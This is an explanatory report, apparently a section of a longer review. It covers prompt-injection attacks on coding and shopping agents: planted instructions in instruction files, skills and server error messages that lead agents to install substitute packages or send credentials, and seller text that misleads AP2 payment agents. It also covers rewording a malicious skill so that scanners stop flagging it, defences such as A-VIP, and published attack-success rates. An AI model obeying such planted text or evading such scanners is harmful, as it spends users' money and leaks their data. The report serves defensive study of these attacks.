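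The data thefts in the last column came from separate trials that did not involve a package. In those trials, the server's error messages contained instructions to find a credential and send it, and the agent followed them using its own tools. Fu and colleagues counted a trial as a success only when the exact fake key arrived. None of the three experiments followed a single attack from the choice of a package to the theft of data.

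The server that received the keys was also local, and the researchers had made it available to the agent. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a sandbox that blocks outside connections would have kept the keys on a real user's computer.

### Detectors and warnings

Instruction files are difficult for prompt-injection detectors because harmless ones also consist of instructions to an agent. Wang and colleagues gave five detectors 100 ordinary instruction files and 100 copies with planted text. One detector missed every attack. Another, which used GPT-5 to judge each file, missed 20% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless files.

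A detector called PIShield had the best balance, missing 21% of malicious files and wrongly flagging 11% of harmless ones. Half of the files in this test were malicious, which is surely far more than in ordinary use. If one file in a thousand were malicious, PIShield would wrongly flag about 110 of the other 999, and most people would soon stop reading the alerts.

Most skill scanners that didn't run the skill did no better in Liu and colleagues' tests. Of three tools that inspect a skill's text and code for known patterns, two found nothing and the third rated the malicious skills low risk. One of the four tools that use AI to judge a skill caught all the malicious skills, and the other three caught none. SandyClaw, a commercial product that runs the skill in a sandbox and monitors what it does, also caught all of them.

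Liu and colleagues then revised one skill using the reasons the tools had given for flagging it. The AI tool that had flagged it now reported no issues, and SandyClaw downgraded it from malicious to suspicious. The revision also made the attack less effective, lowering the rate at which the model named the package from 89.7% to 65.5%.

Fu and colleagues tested no detectors, but they tried adding a general warning about unsafe instructions in error messages and tool results. With that warning, Sonnet 4.5 still installed the untrusted package in every trial. GPT-5.4-mini never installed it, but it also refused every time to install a legitimate package that the test needed. A more explicit security policy reduced Sonnet 4.5's installation rate for the untrusted package to 40% without stopping it from installing the legitimate one. A general rule about installing packages doesn't distinguish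 the two requests, because they differ mainly in which package they name.

### From the laboratory to a real project

All three experiments begin with the planted text already in front of the agent. This is plausible for instruction files and skills, since the TrapDoor attackers tried to get instruction files into well-known projects and the security firm AIR got its test skill into a popular collection within days. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured how often people download a malicious file.

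Fu and colleagues' attack requires more of the attacker, who must control a server that the victim's agent has to use. In a company, the attacker could be a dishonest colleague or someone who has broken into a colleague's system. A person programming alone at home may have no such colleague, but their program might depend on an outside service that an attacker could take over.

The package also has to be available when the agent tries to install it. Wang and colleagues kept their substitutes on a private copy of the Python registry, where nobody would report or remove them. On a public registry, a scanner might flag a malicious package within minutes, as happened with SANDWORM_MODE. The PromptMink attackers got around removals by republishing their code under new names, but an instruction file that names the old package would then be out of date. A substitute that works like numpy is also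 much harder to write than an empty package, and a broken one would quickly attract attention.

No person approved the agents' actions in the experiments with working agents. Wang and colleagues switched off the confirmation steps, and Fu and colleagues ran each trial without intervening. Liu and colleagues assume that users do not check every dependency, which seems fair for people who use agents to save time. An attentive programmer might well notice an unfamiliar name where numpy should be. But agents usually run their code to test it, so reviewing the finished change may protect the project but not the computer, because the agent has already run the package there.

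None of the three experiments used JavaScript, the language of npm. Python results on invented package names can't be assumed to apply to it, because studies disagree about which language is worse. Every model in Churilov's test invented a larger share of its Python package names than of its JavaScript ones, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, whereas Spracklen and colleagues had found a higher rate for JavaScript in 2024. How often agents obey planted text may depend less on the language. Fu and colleagues found overall success rates between 94.3% and 95.9% in all four languages they tested, although they used versions of one small program.

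## Experiments and protocol analyses on agents that pay

Shopping agents choose products based on sellers' descriptions, much as coding agents choose packages based on publishers' descriptions. Some shopping agents can also pay. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that shops, wallets and payment companies could check that a user had authorised an agent's purchase. Three research teams tested or analysed AP2 in 2026, and all three concluded that a seller can influence what the agent buys without breaking any of the protocol's signatures. They used sample software and test systems, so no real customer lost money in these studies.

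### How a purchase works

AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. Software signs a record by combining the record's contents with a secret key to produce a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone then changes a single digit of the price, the check fails. The two main kinds of mandate are the Checkout Mandate, which covers the items and terms and goes to the merchant, and the Payment Mandate, which authorises the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money.

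Version 0.2 of AP2 came out in April 2026. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how a purchase works in this version when the user is present:

1. The user tells the shopping agent what to buy.
2. The agent gets offers from the merchant and puts together a cart.
3. The merchant signs the finished checkout.
4. The agent asks the credential provider, which is the user's digital wallet, for the available payment methods and picks one.
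5. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains the same hash of the signed checkout, a short fingerprint that would be different if the checkout changed.
6. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the mandates to the user. Once the user approves, the software signs them.
7. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase.
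8. The agent gives the merchant the Checkout Mandate and the token. The merchant compares the mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor collects the money.
9. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

The AP2 specification also allows purchases while the user is away. The user first approves "open" mandates, which contain limits, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payees, instead of a finished cart. Later the agent finds a cart that fits those limits, writes "closed" mandates for exactly that cart and signs them with its own key. The credential provider and the merchant check the closed mandates against the open ones before payment.

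Some researchers still use the names from AP2's first version, in which an Intent Mandate recorded the user's goal and a Cart Mandate recorded the chosen items.

### What a valid signature proves

Valid signatures prove that nobody has altered the checkout or the mandates since signing, and they identify the keys that signed. The shared hash proves that the payment belongs to that checkout, so a thief can't attach the Payment Mandate to a different cart.

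AP2's signatures don't show how the agent chose the items in the cart, because it reads the product descriptions and makes its choice before anyone signs. Google's designers knew this. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) quotes AP2's own security document, which calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and tells implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

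Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one desk lamp for under €50 and lets it complete the purchase alone. A shop sells a suitable lamp for €30, but text in the listing leads the agent to add a €39 protection plan. The merchant signs a checkout for €69, the agent signs both mandates, and the hashes match. Every signature is valid, even though the cart is over budget and includes a plan the user never asked for.

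A limit in the open Payment Mandate can stop this payment. If the recorded maximum is €49.99, the credential provider compares it with €69 and refuses to release the token. The comparison doesn't use the shop's text, so clever wording can't affect it. But if the software never recorded the maximum, the credential provider has nothing to compare the price with, and the payment goes through.

| Cart | Signatures | €49.99 limit | Is it what the user wanted? |
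|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, €30 | Valid | Passes | Yes |
| Lamp and protection plan, €69 | Valid | Rejected | No |
| Lamp and unrequested light bulbs, €42 | Valid | Passes | No |
| Another lamp, €49, after the shop falsely said that the €30 one was discontinued | Valid | Passes | Probably not, though it fits the request |

The spending maximum caps the loss but doesn't ensure that the agent chooses well. The user can also set conditions on the purchase itself, but those are in the Checkout Mandate, which the merchant checks, so they give little protection if the merchant planted the injected text.

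A user who is present would see the €69 total before approving it, and could refuse.

### Product rankings and another customer's data

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta published the first of the three studies, *Whispers of Wealth*, in January 2026. They built a shopping system on the first version of AP2, with four agents all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every trial used a request for a pair of basketball shoes for outdoor use.

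The agent gave sensible rankings in ten trials with ordinary product descriptions. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first, and it did so in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the instruction's effect is harder to separate from the product's merits.

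Debi and colleagues measured only the ranking, not how many people would have bought the top product. The user still had to approve the cart and the payment. However, many shoppers pick the first result, which is why sellers pay for that position in ordinary shops.

In the second attack, the user was the attacker and typed the malicious request directly. The system exposed another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials and made a partial attempt in 3 more. With so few trials, the true rate of exposure could be from about 6% to 51%. The result also depends as much on the wallet as on the model, because a wallet that checked who was signed in would have refused the request whatever the agent said.

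### Three attacks in a product description

Louck and colleagues put all their attacks in the merchant's product text, so the victim could be an honest user. They ran Google's unmodified sample software for version 0.2, with the sample agent for purchases made while the user is present. The wallet held the details of 51 invented people.

| Attack | What the agent did if it succeeded | Model | Success rate |
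|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Looked up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
| Branded Whisper | Built a cart that didn't match the listing | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| Selection Whisper | Recommended the more expensive of two suitable products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials |

In Vault Whisper, the merchant's text contained an instruction for the agent to fetch a second customer's payment methods, using an email address the attacker already knew. The wallet accepted any address the agent supplied and returned the name of the payment method, such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which entered the agent's context. The attack leaked private data between customers, but the researchers did not obtain a full card number or charge the second customer's card. The lookup happens before a cart exists, so no limit in a mandate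 can apply to it.

A successful Branded Whisper attack produced a cart with an item the user had not been shown, a changed price, or a total that didn't add up. The cart still passed AP2's signature checks, as the €69 lamp order did.

In Selection Whisper, the merchant makes a false claim, for example that the cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The agent treats the claim as true and recommends the expensive product. This is false advertising aimed at a model, like the boastful package manuals in the PromptMink campaign. It contains no instruction, so training the model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help. A human shopper might well believe the same claim, and the study did not compare agents with people.

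The first two rates come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the attacks' wording. Vault Whisper succeeded in 32% of trials in the first round, 60% in the second and 90% in the third. Branded Whisper's rate rose from 14% to 34% to 56%. The final figures are a reasonable guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve against an undefended system, but a first attempt would succeed much less often.

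The 73.3% figure comes from the successor to the model that Google's sample agents use by default. On the default model, Selection Whisper succeeded in 23.3% of trials, so in this case the newer model was easier to mislead.

Louck and colleagues tried Selection Whisper on seventeen Google models, and it succeeded in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials. The rate was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often checked the seller's claim about stock with the merchant or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Vault Whisper's results varied more, with leak rates from 0% to 100% in a separate comparison of eight models with 20 trials each. Two models with the same price leaked in 95% and 85% of trials.

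The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant without AP2. When they pasted the merchant's claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. It never did so in twelve trials with a page that lacked the claim. The assistant's protection apparently covered text from the user but not text it fetched, which is where a shopping agent gets most of its product information.

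Google accepted the Vault Whisper report as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. The attack still worked on the current sample software when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

### A defence that checks the cart

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). Its main checks test whether each step stays within what the user signed, regardless of how the merchant's text is worded. This resembles the capabilities that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem.

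A-VIP counters Vault Whisper by preventing the agent from naming a customer. The agent sends its session number, and the credential provider works out who is signed in. The provider returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant. An agent that obeys the planted instruction therefore cannot request someone else's payment methods. Louck and colleagues used a program to check every sequence of steps in a small model of this scheme and found no leak. They acknowledge that a simple access check in the wallet would also stop the leak, though it would not prevent someone from reusing a token elsewhere.

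The software defends against Branded Whisper by saving each product, price and currency when the agent displays a listing, and later comparing the cart with that record. It rejects the cart if an item wasn't in the listing, the price has changed, the quantity is too large, the total is wrong or the payee is different. These checks caught all seven kinds of altered cart in the study.

However, describing Branded Whisper as blocked slightly overstates the result. The test set for this attack also includes text that promotes one product or disparages a competitor. Either can lead to a cart that matches the listing exactly, so A-VIP's comparison would detect no mismatch.

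Selection Whisper has the same effect by design. The researchers ran the structural checks on 68 carts from successful Selection Whisper attacks, and all passed because each contained a real product at its displayed price. As a fallback, A-VIP asks the user to confirm when the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product and the user has set no budget. This rule flagged all 68 carts. Among honest purchases in which a more expensive product was the right choice, it also interrupted all 16 without a budget but none of the 8 with one.

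A user may approve the purchase without reading the question. A merchant can also avoid triggering the question by matching the cheapest price, or by bundling an unwanted accessory into a single product. Louck and colleagues write that setting a budget removes unnecessary questions without reducing coverage, but this seems true only if the budget is close to the cheapest suitable price. In the lamp example, the €49 lamp is within the user's budget, so the rule as they describe it would not trigger a question.

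AP2's own limits would have blocked some of the attacks. Google supplies a second sample agent, for purchases while the user is away, that records the permitted payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied those two limits to the results of attacks on 27 models. The payee list blocked all 634 redirected payments, and the maximum blocked all 534 inflated prices. The maximum did not block any of the 597 carts with an unrequested extra, because the total had not changed. The sample agent in the main experiments recorded no limits, so none could be enforced.

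### Version 0.2 and its remaining threats

Researchers had found that someone could reuse a mandate from AP2's first version or attach it to a different transaction. Version 0.2 defends against this by limiting a closed mandate to one purchase and requiring verifiers to reject a second use. The same release introduced purchases without the user present, which removes a chance for the user to notice a strange cart. The agent can still read whatever a merchant writes before anyone signs.

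Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 in August 2026 and listed 48 threats. AP2 doesn't prescribe how companies should arrange their agents and tools, so they considered five designs:

- one agent each for the shopper and the merchant
- the same pair, each with its own MCP server
- a team of agents on each side
- a marketplace that hides several sellers behind one identity
- a shopper's agent and a merchant's agent that share an MCP server

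Eight of the 48 threats reached the high-risk band, which starts at 7.0, in at least one design. To score a threat, the researchers averaged a conventional severity score with a score for features of agents, such as autonomy and tool use. They multiplied the average by 0.97 because they were rating demonstrations rather than attacks seen in real use. Planted text that misleads the agent before signing scored 8.3 and 6.5 on the two measures, for a final score of (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97, or about 7.2.

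These scores are for a company with no protections, and they don't measure how often an attack will happen. One person assigned the original scores. Eight other experts used the same method on a sample of 25 threats and reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. That suggests people can apply the method consistently, but it doesn't show that the scores predict actual harm.

Aviv and colleagues built their own AP2 testbed because no complete public deployment existed and Google's public code covered only part of the protocol. They used it to demonstrate five attacks that together involved all eight high-risk threats.

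In the attack closest to the lamp example, a user wants a camera for no more than $50 and leaves the agent to buy it. The merchant's terms and price quote say that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. An agent that should object accepts this because a recent update weakened its instructions. The user sees the $80 maximum described as headroom and approves it, and the merchant charges $80. The recorded limit doesn't prevent this because the merchant influenced it. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and reject any figure above the user's stated limit.

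This attack requires several failures at once, including a mistake by the user. The other four demonstrations involve a tool with a misleading name, a wallet that mixes up the customers of different merchants, a fallback to AP2's first version, and false fraud-risk data from someone with a stolen card. None of them depends on persuading a model with product text, and companies can fix these problems with ordinary software checks.

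Aviv and colleagues also wrote a scanner that looks for the threats in a company's code. In four of the designs, it found between half and all of the threats they tested. In every run on the design with teams of agents, it missed the threat of planted text misleading an agent.

### Who bears the loss

NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint warning on 22 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks wanted to support shopping by agents but thought the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Customers feared losing money to fraud and were "not sure whether they will be protected".

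The banks also worried that agents would ask for card details and type them directly into websites, or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. AP2's mandates don't protect purchases made outside AP2, such as the fake $3 software licence Zscaler found, which agents were asked to buy by entering card details directly.

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October that banks had detected personal agents working in customers' accounts. If a criminal steals a password and makes a transfer, the customer can say that they never authorised it. It is less clear whether they can say so when they gave the agent access and a fraudster's text then led it to pay.

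In the United States, the law usually caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers. Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* describes an exception that could remove this protection when a consumer gives access to another "person" who then exceeds the authority they were given, and says it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person. Even if it doesn't, someone might argue that the company running it does. Evotek is a technology site, not a legal authority, so its account is only a guide to where the dispute lies.

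In November, the American banks Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers that account holders were responsible for what an outside agent did in their accounts, according to Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The notices show what the banks intend to argue, but a court or regulator could disagree.

Liability is also unresolved in Britain, according to the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, which looks to the Mills Review at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, to address it. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary published on 2 December 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a security think tank, asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying. It concludes that regulation has yet to catch up.

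Until the rules are clearer, much may depend on what each side can prove. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the six banks want a record that an auditor could follow from the customer's request to the payment.

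AP2's mandates could supply part of that record, but they would not always favour the customer. If the lamp buyer paid €69 despite a recorded limit of €49.99, the mandates would show that someone released the money without enforcing the limit. If the agent bought the €49 lamp because of the shop's false claim, the mandates would show a valid payment within the limit, and the buyer would need a copy of the product page the agent read to prove the deception. AP2 doesn't include that page in the signed mandates.

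## Measured resistance of current models

The false product claims in the AP2 experiments misled some models far more often than others. Evaluators measure such differences by showing an agent planted text many times and counting how often it obeys. In the tests that AI companies published in the second half of 2026, their newest models obeyed in fewer than 3% of cases. Outside researchers who could rewrite the text after each failure succeeded much more often, although mostly against slightly older models.

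### How an evaluation works

The evaluator gives an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the week's email, and chooses an attacker's goal, such as forwarding a private message to an outside address. The evaluator then plants an instruction to carry out that goal where the agent will come across it, perhaps in one of the emails. When the agent finishes, a program can check whether the agent forwarded the message and whether the user got a summary.

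Evaluators measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and the share of users' tasks that the agent completes, often called utility. The attack success rate means little without utility, because an agent that refused to open any email would resist every attack but be useless. GPT-5.4-mini came close to this in Fu and colleagues' experiment, where a general warning made it refuse even the package it needed.

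An agent can also follow an attacker's instructions while completing the user's task. *SecPO* (2026) trained a model to resist injection and examined 140 attacks that still succeeded against it. In 75 of them, the model also completed the user's task. In one of these, the user asked the model to repair a project's environment. The project's manual contained an added demand for unrelated code, and the model wrote that code and made the repair. Checking only whether the user's task was done would have missed more than half of the 140 attacks.

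Two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, set the pattern for this kind of test. InjecAgent has more than 1,000 cases, which combine 17 tools that an agent uses for its user with 62 that an attacker would want it to use (*SkillShield*, 2026). *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reports that the 30 agents in InjecAgent's original evaluation followed the injected instructions in up to 47% of cases. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. The original evaluations of both benchmarks used simple agents and injected text that did not change in response to what the agent did.

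OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the robustness evaluations in common use, scoring too close to perfect for the results to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained a model to attack its other models. Other researchers have kept the tasks from older tests and replaced the attacks. *SecPO*, for example, ran attacks on AgentDojo that changed in response to the model. Some newer benchmarks also use longer tasks. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy while an attacker tries to steal data or tamper with a system.

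### Figures from the developers

AI companies publish their prompt injection results in system cards, the testing and safety reports released with new models. One Anthropic card divides the results into external red teaming (attacks by outside testers), a live bug bounty, and attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or browse the web. The division matters because a model's resistance can vary widely between settings.

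The figures below are for models earlier than Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2. Anthropic released the two Claude models on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder. The GPT-6 Sol figure comes from OpenAI, as reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

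| Model and date | Setting | Conditions | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
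| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding | Adaptive attack, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | General benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
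| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Indirect injection | Converted from a robustness score of 97.13% | 2.87% | Cross |

These rows come from different tests, so they do not form a ranking. Even two coding figures from the same company can be hard to compare. Opus 4.6 scored 0% in February, and Digital Applied reports 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, or Anthropic may have made the test harder.

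Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons across tests. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but attacks often worked when it operated a computer through the screen. Added safeguards lowered the chance that an attacker would succeed within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Models have improved on Gray Swan's benchmark over a few months. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result to date, at 2.6%, and Opus 5 then improved on it. Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with different protections against misuse, scored 2.8%, so a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between two models means very little.

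The 0% for Opus 5 in the browser is impressive, but it comes from only 129 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of possible attacks, seeing no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. They cannot be a random sample, because nobody has a list of all possible attacks to draw from.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included. Anthropic ran the coding and computer-use tests without the extra safeguards it adds in its products, so its customers may have more protection than the model had in those tests.

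OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The lower score, which implies about one failure in 35, is the relevant one for an agent that reads web pages and package manuals.

PromptArmor describes *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model has held up well on other tests, though it isn't immune. PromptArmor is a security firm that promotes the benchmark by its high attack success rates, so the results are better evidence that attacks on the tested models are possible than of how often they would succeed against an ordinary user.

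### Outside tests of coding agents

*Beyond the Payload* (2026), published in August, tested coding agents on repositories that contained planted instructions. The researchers put the text in a configuration file when the user asked the agent to prepare the project for use, and in a test file when the user asked it to run the project's tests. They recorded how often the attack succeeded and how often the agent raised an alert. These are the results for the plainly worded requests:

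| Agent and model | Preparing the project: attack succeeded | Preparing the project: agent raised an alert | Running tests: attack succeeded | Running tests: agent raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 33.3% | 51.3% | 10.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 32.5% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 38.9% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

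When the agent was running tests, the attack was more than four times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.4 in Codex as in OpenCode, another coding agent. The program around the model can evidently matter as much as the model, and a score for GPT-5.4 alone would hide this. All four agents raised far fewer alerts when the text was in a test file, probably because the user had asked them to run whatever the file contained.

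The user's wording may matter too. When Codex with GPT-5.4 prepared the project, the attack succeeded in 17.5% of runs with a terse, indirect request and 37.5% with a vague one full of typing errors. The percentages are consistent with about 40 runs per combination, so chance could explain part of the gap. Rates can be even higher when the text is in an instruction file, as in the package experiments by Wang and colleagues.

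Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a safety classifier replaces most requests for the user's approval. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. Then, in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported a targeted attack on the same setup that worked in 60–80% of a small number of attempts. The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured an average over scenarios it had prepared, whereas wunderwuzzi needed to find only one weakness.

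Public contests and bug bounties can find such weaknesses because many people with different ideas take part. Maloyan and Namiot mention two early examples: HackAPrompt, a global competition that documented 29 attack techniques, and TensorTrust, which collected more than 500,000 examples of attacks and defences from the public. Anthropic's live bug bounty applies the same idea to agents. The successful entries are more informative than the success rate, because the rate depends on who enters and how often they resubmit ideas that have already failed.

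### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same planted text for every model. Much of that text may have been written for older models, and developers can train new ones on similar examples. A good score then shows that the model resists known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the text after seeing how the agent responds. Real attackers can do the same by practising on their own copy of an agent.

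The best-known evidence that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which tested twelve published defences against attacks adjusted to each defence. Success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). The defences had looked strong because their developers had tested them against fixed attacks.

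Tests of whole agents show a similar gap. In October, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reported results for seven models on the same 1,024 browser tasks. For each task, the researchers started with an existing injection and revised it until the attack worked or they reached 64 attempts. The table has five of the seven models. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer to the user, and others to change something in an application.

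| Model | Original text | Adapted, to change the answer | Adapted, to change an application | Adapted, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

Results on the fixed test were a poor predictor of results on the adaptive one. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of all seven models on the original text, and Sonnet 5's rate was four times as high, but Sonnet 5 was much harder to fool than GPT-5.5 once the researchers began revising the text. Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 had identical rates on the original text, but their rates differed by almost 17 percentage points after the revisions.

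The column for changes to an application is the most relevant to payments and files, because an agent has to change something to spend money or send a document. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted attacks aimed at such changes much better than attacks aimed at their answers. A false answer can still cost the user money, as the phishing message from bunq's assistant could have done.

The researchers had a program that reported whether each attempt had worked, which some attackers lack. An attacker who plants text in a public package may never learn why it failed on a stranger's computer. Practising on a private copy of the agent makes up for this only if the copy has a similar model, tools and settings.

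Adaptive attackers also differ in skill, so a model that resists one may not resist another. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, from November 2026, found that Siren, which it describes as the only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker, had a very low success rate even against the previous generation of models. The researchers then built their own attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes as they search for text that works, and found that injections still succeeded against frontier models. Highly capable models seemed particularly good at working together in this way. A model's measured resistance could therefore fall over time even if the model doesn't change, because attackers get better models to search with.

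Searching for a successful attack can be cheap. In the *SecPO* experiments, successful attacks on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, before the researchers trained it to resist, took an average of 109 queries and cost an average of $5.92. These averages exclude failed searches, so the expected cost of finding an attack was higher. But an attacker who finds text that works can use it on many people.

### Repeated attempts

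If k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is about 63%. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and neither is true of real attacks.

The formula was far off for Opus 4.6's computer-use results. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding within eight attempts and would be practically certain to succeed within 200. The actual rate reached 78.6% only after 200 attempts. The most likely reason is that the 17.8% was an average over easy cases, where attacks soon succeeded, and hard ones, where repeating the attack did little. In the extreme case, a 1% average could come from one scenario where the attack always works and 99 where it never does, and the success rate would still be 1%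 after a hundred attempts at each.

Attackers who adapt can succeed more often than the calculated rate. For GPT-5.5, whose single-attempt rate in *BrowseSafe++* was 0.49%, the formula gives success on 27% of tasks after 64 independent attempts. The researchers reached 65% because they learned from their failures, which gave later attempts a better chance than the first. For Sonnet 5 in the same experiment, the formula gives 73%, but the actual rate was 31%. Evaluators have to measure the success rate after many attempts, because they can't reliably calculate it from the rate after one.

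Readers also need to know whether a published attack success rate counts scenarios or individual attempts. Fable 5's rate in coding was 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario. That would be reassuring if it were the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. If it were the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

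The calculation is simpler when an attacker targets many people and doesn't care who the victims are. If 100,000 agents read a planted text and obey it 0.1% of the time on average, the attacker can expect about 100 successes. That expected number is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but independence affects how much the actual number varies. If all the agents use the same model and settings, the text may work on nearly all of them or on none.

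### Where the 50–80% and 85% figures come from

Two much higher figures often appear in discussions of coding agents. Chu writes that "Maloyan et al." evaluated products including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor and found attack success rates of 50–80%. Chu's source is probably Maloyan and Namiot's January 2026 review, which covers all three products and describes the same kind of Copilot flaw that Chu also mentions. But Maloyan and Namiot ran no experiments of their own, and their review contains no 50–80% range.

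The figure in the review closest to Chu's 50–80% is 41–84%, from AIShellJack, a 2025 experiment that used 314 planted texts to try to make coding tools run an attacker's commands. Maloyan and Namiot first give 41–84% as the range across platforms, then assign the 84% to attempts to steal data and the 41% to attempts to gain lasting access to the computer. Chu may have rounded the range or had another paper in mind. The 50–80% figure should not count as a measurement of any of the three products, because it can't be traced to an experiment.

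The abstract of Maloyan and Namiot's review states that adaptive attacks succeed against state-of-the-art defences more than 85% of the time. The review draws mainly on three earlier works, and the number 85% also appears prominently in its account of one of them, the benchmark MCPSecBench. There, however, it means that more than 85% of the attack types compromised at least one major platform. An attack that always worked on one of three platforms and never on the other two would count as a full success by this measure, even though its average success rate would be 33%.

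Maloyan and Namiot's review takes its figures for adaptive attacks from *The Attacker Moves Second*. The review's table lists bypass rates of 78% to 93% for six injection detectors, only three of which are above 85%. Yet Maloyan and Namiot also write that the attacks' success rates exceeded 90% against all twelve defences, which contradicts the 78% in their table. In their conclusion, they instead give 90% as the share of published defences that adaptive attacks can bypass.

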